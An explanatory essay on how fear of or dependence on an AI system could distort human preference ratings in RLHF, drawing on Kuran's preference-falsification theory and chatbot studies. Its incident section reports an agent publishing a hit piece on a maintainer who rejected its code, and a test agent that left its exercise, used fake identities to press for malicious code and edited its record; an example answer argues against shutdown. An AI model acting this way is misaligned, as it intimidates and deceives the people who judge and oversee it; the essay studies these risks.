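# Preference learning when human raters fear the system they are rating

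## What does it mean for a rater to fear the AI system being rated?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgments. People compare a system's answers, and developers use their choices to train the system to give the kind of answers people pick. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and remains one part of how companies finish their language models. A rater is anyone whose judgments help to train or assess a system, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Preference learning depends on honest judgments, but a rater who fears the system, or needs it, may have reason to misreport what they think.

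Suppose someone asks a system what should happen if its operators decide to switch it off, and a rater compares two answers. In answer A, the system accepts the decision and offers to help with the handover. In answer B, it argues that it has earned more autonomy and that nobody should switch it off without its consent. The rater thinks A is clearly better, but she wonders who will see her choice. The company that owns the system advertises the system's independence and may not welcome her view. The system itself, or a successor years from now, might find the record and hold it against her. So she picks B, and her recorded choice looks the same as that of a colleague who found B persuasive.

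Her private preference is A, the answer she would choose if no one could react to her choice, but her reported preference, the one she enters, is B. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means reporting a preference other than one's private one because of perceived pressure.

### From a choice to a trained system

RLHF turns choices like hers into behaviour in three steps. First, developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main sources, professional raters whom AI companies hire through data vendors and the public. An app may ask a user to pick between two answers, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. (Whether users' picks go into training or only into evaluation varies by product.) Some rating forms allow a tie. Others have used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring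 one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no neutral point for a nervous rater to choose. Developers then reduce the eight points to A or B before training.

Second, the developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given question and answer. Third, they train the system itself. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters influence this last step only through the reward model.

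The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from human choices between short video clips. For the two answers above it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

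Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that the rater chooses A. A lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded win therefore raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, and a choice made out of fear has as much effect as a sincere one.

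The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that reported preferences differ from private preferences only by random noise. In the standard derivation, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the rater perceives the worth of each option plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever comes out higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. Some versions allow for sloppier raters by multiplying the reward difference by a "rationality coefficient", and a low value pulls every probability towards 50%. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better.

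Neither adjustment describes the rater who picked B. Under the 10% rule, the chance that A wins becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05, which is still above one half whenever A has the higher reward, so random error weakens a preference without reversing it. Fear moves votes only away from the answer that raters think the system dislikes, and if enough raters give way, the recorded majority reverses. Lambert gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" compared with judgments that AI models produce. A fear that many raters share would be a bias, but his rule comes from experience of building models, not from a test for fear. He lists the effect of professional raters' workplace on what they enter as an open question.

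The same assumption matters more generally for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want. Much of what people want is for themselves, such as an income, company, or a say over their own lives. The rater may favour A simply because she does not want a machine making her decisions. People can easily hide such wants, and may do so because admitting them can look bad next to a professed concern for the common good. If people under pressure all profess an aim that none of them holds, a system that learns that aim perfectly will serve none of them. This argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, and it gives no reason to think that pressure on one subject corrupts every other judgment a person makes.

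### Threat and dependence

Two different expectations can make a rater switch from A to B. Under threat, the rater expects the system or its owner to punish her for voting for A. Under dependence, the rater expects to lose something he needs, such as income, help or companionship, even if nobody is angry with him. For example, a lonely user who talks to the system every evening thinks A is the better answer, but he suspects that repeated votes for A will lead the company to replace his companion with something tamer. He votes for B to keep it as it is.

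The same loss can involve either threat or dependence. A paid rater is under threat if she thinks the company will drop her for giving unwelcome answers, but she is dependent on the system if she thinks the company will cancel the whole project when it scores badly. Hiding who cast which vote should reassure the worker who fears being singled out. It does little for the man with the companion, because what he fears depends on the total, whether or not anyone knows how he voted. This is an inference from how RLHF works, and it would be weaker for a user who realised how little one vote changes the total.

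The lonely user's vote for B counts as falsified, even though he does want his companion to stay. A private preference is what a rater would choose if no one could react, and retraining is a reaction. Lambert mentions a distinction from development economics between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). Raters are asked which answer is better, but this user votes for what he would like to happen. A user who is so fond of the system that he sincerely finds B the better answer is not falsifying, even if there is reason to worry about him.

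### What fear is easily confused with

Politeness can also lead a rater to record B when she should record A. A rater who habitually softens criticism might do the same for a machine that writes in the first person and seems to mind being criticised. Unlike a fearful rater, she expects no harm from being candid and would just feel rude. Both fear and politeness differ from sycophancy, the well-documented tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them, because here the rater changes what she says to try to please the system.

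A deceived rater reports her private preference accurately, but the preference rests on a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, and the raters mistook this for grasping. Language models can get a similar result by sounding confident when they are wrong. In the shutdown case, a deceived rater might choose B because it contains a false but convincing story about what happened the last time someone switched a system off. Deception and fear can also combine, if a system exaggerates what it can do to people who vote against it.

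A frightened rater has a preference and conceals it, unlike a rater who has no real opinion. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 91% of secretly swapped choices went undetected, which suggests that people often hold a choice between two unfamiliar texts so loosely that they will accept its opposite as their own. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rating responses into four kinds, ranging from no preference to a genuine one, but none of the four is a genuine preference that the rater conceals. Casper and colleagues' list of rater problems, which includes harmful opinions, deliberate sabotage and carelessness, also omits fear of the system.

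A thought experiment separates most of these states. Suppose the rater who picked B learns for certain that no one can ever react to her choice. If she was afraid, she switches to A. If she was deceived, she stays with B, and if she had no opinion, she may pick either. Politeness is harder to distinguish from fear, because a polite rater may also choose more freely when no one can react. A better test for politeness is to tell her that the system will see her choice but can do nothing about it, which should remove fear but not politeness. These predictions follow from the definitions, but real raters will often be in more than one state at once and may not be able to say which.

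### What the rater has to believe

The threat of punishment changes a rater's report only if she believes that the system, a successor or the owner can see her choice, trace it to her, and act on it, now or later. She will misreport if she wrongly thinks she is being watched, and will answer freely if she doesn't know her choices are recorded.

It is easiest to believe that a rater's choices can be seen. The system's owner can see them because it collects them. What the system itself can see depends on the set-up. Lambert notes that when raters judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer. The system therefore has that answer available when it writes its next reply, though it need not be told what the rejected answer was. In a single comparison, the system has no such information, and the choice affects it only through later training, mixed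 with the choices of many other people.

Tracing a choice to a person is routine in paid work. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's early data collection involved selecting raters who agreed with its researchers' judgments. The selection was for quality control, but it required the company to track who chose what. A rater who knows about such screening can reasonably think that her choices can be traced to her and that her income depends on them. The system itself, and not just its owner, can trace them only if someone gives it access to the records.

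A system's owner can act against a rater by ending their contract. A chatbot that only returns text can do little more than reply unpleasantly, while a system with access to email or personnel software could do more. It is difficult to reassure raters about future actions because rating data can be stored for years, and a promise about what today's system can read does not cover a more capable one that somebody may later build and connect to the archive.

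These beliefs can be put together in a rough inequality. The rater falsifies when

p_see × p_trace × p_act × L > v

where the three probabilities are her own estimates (each assuming that the previous step has happened), L is the loss she expects, and v is the value she places on reporting honestly. This is bookkeeping, not a model that anyone has fitted to raters' behaviour. It does show why small suspicions could matter. If any one of the probabilities is zero, the fear has no effect. But suppose she puts the three together at one in ten thousand, and the loss is a job worth $20,000 a year. The expected cost of honesty is then $2 for one click, and Lambert gives about a dollar as the low end of what a developer pays for a human comparison. On the other side of the inequality, v may be small, because her pay is the same whether she enters A or B and one comparison among thousands barely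 moves the reward model. What remains is mostly conscience and pride in the work.

The lonely user's fear requires fewer beliefs. He doesn't have to believe that his ratings can be traced to him, only that ratings change the system and that his own could help decide how it changes.

Both of them, however, must think they know which answer the party they fear prefers. In the shutdown case, B looks like the obvious guess for the system. A developer that wanted an obedient product would prefer A, and a rater who feared that developer would choose A whatever she thought of it. With two recipes for lentil soup, there is usually no such preference to guess, so a frightened rater's choice should be about as good as anyone else's.

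## Is there evidence that raters fear or depend on AI systems today?

Direct evidence about frightened raters is scarce. The closest research concerns ordinary chatbot users, who act as raters when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it covers dependence far better than fear. The evidence on fear consists of a consumer survey with a half-joking question, experiments on politeness towards computers, and two incidents from 2026 in which AI agents pressured people who obstructed them.

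### Users who depend on a chatbot

The largest data set on dependence comes from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations held there between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm to users: coming to believe false things, adopting value judgments that are not really their own, and acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a user believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have caused such harm, which they call disempowerment potential.

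To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the system as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it in daily life, and vulnerability, for instance during a personal crisis. Software then grouped similar conversations, and a model summarized each group. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one step of the human grade, though this is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

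Severe cases are rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe vulnerability appeared in roughly 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to the system as an authority in 1 in 3,900. The threshold for "severe" is high. A user might say that they cannot get through the day without the system. Including moderate cases, Sharma and colleagues found signs of reliance in about 3,850 conversations, or 1 in 390.

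The attached users most resemble the man who votes to keep his companion as it is. Some had named the system and celebrated anniversaries with it. They kept files meant to preserve its identity between sessions, and the prospect of losing it distressed them. In one group of severe cases, more than half described the relationship as real, not role-play. Such people have something to lose if a company retrains the model. Sharma and colleagues tracked attachment partly because users might put pleasing the AI above their own interests, but this is a hypothesis, and they did not test whether it affects ratings.

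The users who treated the system as an authority are harder to interpret. Some sounded submissive, calling it "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and telling it that it knew better than they did. In the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role, the system was most often an expert or mentor. Some of the master-and-servant talk came from role-play. The next most common category was a classifier error, in which users had ordered the AI to call *them* master. Some users did sincerely defer, but many people enjoy having someone else decide, and the summaries gave no sign that these users expected the system to harm them.

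These rates also limit how much damage dependence could do to a general-purpose assistant. If users with severe reliance rated as often as everyone else and misreported every time, they would account for 0.04% of the ratings, or about 0.26% with moderate cases included. That is too few to reverse a majority on most questions. The share would be larger on the subjects these users discuss most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The share would presumably be larger still on an app that, unlike Claude.ai, sells companionship.

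### What the thumbs data can tell us

Sharma and colleagues also used the same method to grade more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of harm. For example, a user who asks whether her partner is manipulative tends to be satisfied when the AI tells her that he certainly is.

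Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment. In a typical case, a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. Users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave above-average ratings, probably because they did not know the belief was false.

None of this shows fear or preference falsification. The simplest explanation for the extra thumbs up is that people like answers that agree with them or make a decision for them. A user who sincerely likes such an answer is not falsifying a preference, even if the answer is bad for them. Nobody has tested whether these users would rate differently if no one could react to their ratings.

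The thumbs-down ratings from users with regrets don't show that raters are unafraid, even though these users had trusted the system enough to act on its advice and still marked it down. The classifier could recognise regret only when a user expressed it during the conversation, so it would miss anyone who was unhappy but afraid to say so, and that person might well leave a thumbs up.

The data are a poor test for two more reasons. The researchers compared ratings by kind of harm, not by how dependent the user was, so the result doesn't show whether dependent users rate more generously than others. Users also rated whole conversations instead of choosing between two answers. Anthropic treats this feedback as anonymous, which should make it harder to trace a rating to a person. But pressing the feedback button also shares the full conversation, and a user who has confided in the system for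 months may not feel very anonymous.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model), because developers do not simply train a model to collect thumbs up. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering answer, for instance with a request to confirm a dubious claim. The researchers kept the 360 that drew such answers most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus marked which were disempowering.

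The researchers used best-of-N sampling. They drew N of the answers, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger values of N. With N = 1 the pick is random, and as N grows, the picks follow the model's scoring more closely. If the model favored disempowering answers, their share of the picks would have risen with N, but it stayed roughly level. The users' preference for these answers had not produced a strong bias toward them in this preference model, though the model did not discourage them either.

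The prompts were artificial, and the marking sometimes gave similar answers different labels. A more basic limit for studying fear is that the prompts concerned users' beliefs, relationships and decisions. A frightened rater would misreport on questions where the system seems to have a stake, such as whether its operators may switch it off, and a reward model could pass this test despite having a large bias on those questions.

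Dependence may be growing. In the thumbs data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, and so did signs of vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

### Polite in case of an uprising

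Some people say they are polite to AI because they are afraid of it. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey by its publisher, Future, of 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. About half of them used AI. Of those users, 67% in the US and 71% in Britain said they were polite to it, and 17% to 18% of the polite users gave the risk of a robot uprising as their reason. That is 12% of AI users in each country, or roughly 60 people in total.

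This is weak evidence of fear. A robot uprising is a common joke, and the survey could not distinguish people who meant it from people who chose it because it was funnier. The percentages for the two reasons for politeness, courtesy and the uprising, add up to 100% in both countries, so respondents apparently had no other options. Someone who says "please" because they think it produces better answers would have had to pick one of the two.

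The survey also asked about saying "please" to AI systems as a precaution. In the inequality for when a rater falsifies, v is close to zero for this behavior, because typing "please" doesn't go against anyone's convictions. Someone who sees even a one-in-a-million chance that robots will take revenge therefore has enough reason to type it. Calling a worse answer better is harder for a person with a conscience, and the survey didn't measure whether these 60 people would do it.

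Behaviour looks different from what people reported. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model classify the user's tone in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5% blunt, meaning terse requests with no softening words, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. Only 0.4% were deferential, meaning the user was so apologetic or hesitant that they subordinated their own authority.

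In the same data, about half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79% of those the user took active steps to fix it. People corrected errors and challenged the model's reasoning, and some used urgency or emotional appeals to push past a refusal, which suggests that these users were not intimidated.

In the survey, 70% of people said they are polite, while a model labeled only 6% of conversations polite or deferential, but the two figures measure different things. The survey counted people and included users of smart speakers, while Shao and colleagues counted conversations on one website more than a year later. People also like to describe themselves as courteous. The labels could be wrong too. Shao and colleagues refined each definition until the model agreed with human labels on samples of ten conversations, which is too small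 a check to establish that the labels are accurate for a category holding 0.4% of the data.

Tone is an indirect sign of fear. The deferential group includes people who apologise to everyone out of habit, and a frightened person can type short commands and still hesitate to give a thumbs down. However, given the 0.4% figure, it is unlikely that many users of this chatbot are openly in awe of it.

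### Politeness without fear

People can also rate a machine too kindly without being afraid of it. The classic evidence is from Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), who ran two studies of 30 people each. They started from the observation that people judge a teacher's lesson more kindly when the teacher asks them about it than when a stranger does. A computer tutored each participant, tested them, and then gave a favourable evaluation of its own performance. Participants then rated the computer on a long list of adjectives, a third of them on the same computer, a third on a different computer, and a third on paper.

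Participants who rated a computer on that same computer gave it higher ratings. The effect appeared whether the computer used text or a recorded voice. The participants were experienced computer users who knew the machine had no feelings, and when asked, they denied having been polite to it. They also had nothing to fear from it. Ratings can therefore shift with the apparent audience even when raters expect no consequences, so such a shift is not enough to show fear.

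The size of the effect, and whether it still holds today, are less certain. With ten people in each group, the averages of two groups must differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. That is a big difference for this kind of research, and small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one later attempt to reproduce the result. That attempt, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different materials. They used robots, and their data did not support the idea. The failure could mean that the original effect was a fluke, that it does not extend to robots, or that people have since grown used to machines that talk.

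The nearest recent experiment gives little support to the guess that the effect is stronger now because chatbots converse much better than computers did in the 1990s. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa (2026) asked 108 people to judge four moral dilemmas, gave them AI advice and let them discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot was warm and caring, spoke as if it shared the user's problem, or was neutral. On average, its manner made no significant difference to how far people moved their judgments towards the advice.

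However, the participants barely noticed the difference in manner, so the experiment was a weak test of warmth. In an exploratory analysis, people who started with little confidence in their own judgment did follow the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. That finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It also concerns taking advice, and people may follow a chatbot's advice without inflating their ratings of it.

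If politeness affects AI ratings, it probably affects some formats more than others. The thumbs buttons in a chat window resemble the condition in which participants evaluated a computer on that same computer, because the user rates the system on its own screen. A paid rater working in separate software is closer to the participants who gave their evaluations on another machine across the room. Politeness can also raise a single score, but it gives a rater no reason to choose one of two answers from the same system over the other, unless the system seems to prefer one. These points are inferences from the design of the experiments, and no one has measured these effects on raters.

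### Two people who turned an agent down

A fear can be reasonable even if few people have it yet. In each of two incidents in 2026, a person had to decide whether to accept work from an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Both people maintained open-source software and reviewed changes that others proposed to its code. They were judging what an AI system had produced, and the system could find out what they decided, but they were not raters because no one was collecting their decisions to train or assess a model.

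In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project's policy requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that the post mixed personal information with invented details. The agent later apologised.

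This case met every condition for a rater to fear punishment. Shambaugh's decision was public and carried his name, and the agent had the means to act against him. But the loss was small. He called the attack ineffectual, wrote that he could handle a blog post, and did not give in.

He worried about the future, and asked what would happen if a personnel department used a chatbot to screen his next job application and the chatbot found the post and took the agent's side. This is a fear of a later system with access to old records, and he had a concrete reason for it. He also wrote that he had composed his reply to the agent mostly for future agents that would read the page. He wanted to teach them how to behave, and the reply did not flatter them, but it shows that at least one person who judges AI work already chooses his words with AI readers in mind.

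It remains uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They also claimed to have sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words. A file that defined the agent's personality contained an instruction not to back down and described the agent as a programming god.

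Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites 59 hours of unbroken activity that included the code request, the attack and the apology. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and there are no logs beyond the agent's public actions. Willison (2026), in a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted that the behaviour was plausible for such an agent but that an owner could also easily prompt it. Shambaugh thinks the answer makes little practical difference to people in his position, because personalised attacks have become easy to produce either way. It does affect what a rater should fear, because if the operator ordered the attack, the case is a reason to fear the people who run AI systems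 more than the systems.

The July 2026 case had no hidden operator. An AI agent left a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

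No one had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the test conditions were unusual. The testers had switched on internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and they had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its permitted scope, though it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten. It found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar conduct outside testing.

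AISI reported that the evidence so far was mixed on whether the agent understood that its targets were real. It could not say when the agent knew it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

These cases give a rater more reason to think a system would act against her if it has internet access, accounts and a goal she is blocking. They give her little more reason to think so of a chatbot that only returns text and never learns how she voted. Both agents were trying to get code approved, not to get good ratings, though training that rewards influence over raters could in principle produce similar conduct towards them. People also can't count on an operator to step in. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in AISI's test and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring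 the agents. It is encouraging that in both cases a person stopped the agent by saying no, but cases in which someone quietly gives in are less likely to come to light.

### Paid raters and their employers

People who rate for a living have a more ordinary reason to be careful about their ratings, because an employer that tracks their choices can also end their contracts. None of the studies above covers such workers, so what follows is reasoning about their incentives, not evidence of how they behave.

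Fear of the employer and fear of the system can bias ratings in opposite directions. In the shutdown case, a rater who prefers B enters A for fear of a company that wants an obedient product, while a colleague who prefers A enters B for fear of the system. Their errors partly cancel in the totals, so a reward model could look unbiased even though both raters misreported.

The two fears merge when an employer uses an AI model to check raters' work. Suppose a vendor drops anyone who agrees with the checking model on fewer than 90% of comparisons, and a rater's honest choices agree with it on 85%. To keep her job, she has to reverse at least five honest choices in every hundred, and she will do so wherever she thinks she can guess the model's answer. She copies the model's preferences because she is afraid of the vendor. If many raters do the same, agreement between humans and the model rises,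 and the developer may take that as a sign of better data.

Raters may also fear, with reason, that the system will take their jobs. Sharma et al. and Shao et al. both used Claude models to label very large numbers of conversations, and needed people only to design the labels and check samples. In the past, human annotators would have done this work, or it would not have been done on this scale. But fear of replacement alone doesn't give a rater a reason to choose one response over another. She might work carelessly, sabotage the data, or follow the guidelines more strictly in the hope that the company will keep her longer than other raters. Her fear would produce the kind of misreporting at issue here only if she thought a particular answer would save her job.

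Shao and colleagues found 17,004 conversations in which people talked to Claude about AI's effect on work. A model graded the conversations and judged about 2% of the users pessimistic and 63% optimistic. These figures are weak evidence about paid raters, because people who dislike AI are less likely to use Claude, and worried users might tone down their opinion of AI when giving it to an AI.

Raters who fear their employer should favour the responses it is known to want on any subject, even when they judge another company's model. Raters who fear the system should change their ratings mainly when the system seems to have something at stake. The most informative case would be a rater who chooses response B although her employer's guidelines favour response A, because either she believes B is better or something worries her more than displeasing her employer.

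## How do people answer when they fear the one they are judging?

No one has measured how people rate an AI system they fear, but people have long had to judge governments, sellers and managers who could punish them for it. The evidence below comes from those settings, and applying any of it to people rating AI systems is inference.

### What a person weighs before answering

Timur Kuran first set out his theory in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), as an account of open voting. In his account, people follow their private preferences in a secret ballot, but in public they also respond to social pressure and to the satisfaction of being honest, and they misstate their preferences when they gain more than they lose by doing so. A policy that few people want can therefore win strong public support.

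Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, divides the utility a person gets from stating a view into three parts. Rasmusen's 1996 *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* explains them with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose someone would like a policy of 30, but others would react best if she said 70. Her intrinsic utility, which is her satisfaction with the outcome, is highest if society chooses 30. Her expressive utility, the satisfaction of speaking truthfully, is highest if she says 30. Her reputational utility depends on how others react, so it is highest if she says 70. She says 30 if she cares little about her reputation, and 70 if she cannot affect the outcome and doesn't much mind lying. Most people would end up somewhere in between.

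An earlier version, which Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used to explain revolutions, leaves out the outcome:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the person's private preference and y is the one she reports. R is the utility of being known to hold y, and N is the utility of integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. Kuran dropped the outcome because one person among millions has almost no effect on it. This version suits a paid rater who enters one comparison among thousands. It has the same trade-off as the inequality in the first section, between the expected punishment and the value of honesty. It doesn't suit the lonely user who votes to keep his companion, because he votes only to affect the outcome.

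Economists often infer what people want from what they do. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, objected that a man who joins a riot reveals only that he would rather riot than not. He may not want to change the government and may join because he thinks it is dangerous to stay out. Similarly, a rater who picks one answer over another may think it is better or may fear the consequences of picking the other.

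People who hide a preference usually have to hide their reasons for it too. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting what one knows under perceived pressure. Suppose the rater in the shutdown case has entered B and the form asks her why. She can't admit that she was afraid, so she writes that B is more thoughtful about the system's interests and leaves out what she noticed about A, such as its offer to help with the handover.

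The false reason could do more damage than the false vote, because a developer might use it to revise the rating guidelines or show it to new raters as an example of good work. Kuran argues that when critics keep quiet for long enough, younger people never hear the objections and come to support the status quo sincerely. If this happened among raters, the newest ones would really prefer B, and a test for fear would not detect any. It is unknown whether turnover in a rating workforce is enough to produce this effect.

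### Ten people and their thresholds

In Kuran's theory, the pressure on each person depends on what everyone else says, because each side rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already introduced a simple model of such situations, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does.

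Ten people who all dislike a government might differ in how many critics each must see before speaking out, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks out alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one critic and joins in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first person still speaks out, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two critics. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of public critics drops from ten to one. An observer who counted critics would conclude that the second group was far more content than the first, although the two groups are almost identical.

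Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. In one of his worked examples, everyone publicly supports the government as long as they expect the opposition's share of support to stay below 20%. If something convinces them that it is above 20%, support for the opposition climbs to 100%. He notes that a CIA study in September 1977 judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before his monarchy ended. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) gives the same explanation for the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

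These histories fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Intelligence agencies make mistakes for many reasons, and any unexpected revolution easily fits a theory that revolutions will be surprising.

The ten-person example also exaggerates how fragile the process is, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated Granovetter's original 100-person version but made each person's behaviour slightly random by replacing the strict threshold with a logistic curve, the same shape that the Bradley–Terry model uses. They also allowed people who had spoken out to fall silent again. At the lower of their two main noise levels, when one person in a hundred has spoken, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of speaking at the next step instead of no chance. The process can therefore get past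 a missing threshold. With this small amount of noise, most of the unpredictability disappeared.

### Raters who cannot see each other

Thresholds probably matter much less for people who rate an AI. A paid rater usually works alone and can't see what others have entered. She has no count of dissenters to compare with her threshold, so one brave colleague's vote for A doesn't embolden her. A developer therefore can't expect falsification among raters to collapse suddenly, as it did in Eastern Europe.

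The source of the pressure also differs. Kuran's citizens fear one another, so the pressure on them eases as people change sides. A rater who fears the system or its owner faces the same threat however her colleagues vote, unless she thinks there is safety in numbers. Safety in numbers depends on her beliefs about other raters, which she can form without seeing any votes. She may hear from colleagues in a chat group, or her vendor may show her how often she agrees with the majority. If every rater privately prefers A but thinks she is the only one, they could all keep entering B.

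Thresholds would matter more on a platform that shows running vote totals or puts users' names next to their votes. For ordinary paid comparisons, the useful part of the theory is each rater's trade-off between avoiding punishment and being honest.

### Why a frightened person may not stay silent

Someone who is afraid to criticise the government can answer "don't know", and some political scientists have used the share of such answers to measure preference falsification. Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, argues that this works only when repression is mild. A government knows that its supporters have no reason to avoid a question about it, so it can take a "don't know" as faint criticism. Critics who are a little afraid may therefore decline to answer, but those who are more afraid will praise the government.

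His model puts answers on a scale from 1, the most critical, to 5, the answer the regime likes best, with nonresponse in the middle at 3. Each person balances the cost of displeasing the regime against the discomfort of misreporting. Both costs grow with the square of the distance, and the best answer is a weighted average:

x* = (d × regime's answer + c × true answer) / (d + c)

Here d is the strength of repression and c is how much the person minds misreporting. Suppose a strong critic's true answer is 1 and her c is 0.5. If d is 0.1, x* is about 1.7, which rounds to the nearest option, 2, a mild criticism. If d is 0.5, x* is exactly 3 and she doesn't answer. If d is 0.9, x* is about 3.6, which rounds to 4, and she reports mild support for the government.

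Shamaileh simulated 2,000 states, half democratic and half authoritarian, and gave each the same 1,000 citizens with the same true opinions. He scored the states on an existing index, which subtracts nonresponse on harmless questions from nonresponse on questions about the regime. The average was 0.029 for autocracies and 0.025 for democracies, so the index barely distinguished the two groups. One highly repressive state, where about 42% of citizens were critics and none of those critics gave a critical answer, had the same score as two states with little repression.

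Real surveys show similar patterns. In Uzbekistan, less than 3% of respondents to the World Values Survey said they lacked confidence in the government, and less than 2% didn't answer. In Pakistan in 2001, many people didn't answer, but more than half criticised the government openly. Some of the Uzbeks' confidence may have been real, since the survey can't show what they privately thought. The simulation also assumes that the regime dislikes silence. Shamaileh accepts that if a regime punished only open criticism, nonresponse could be a reasonable measure of fear.

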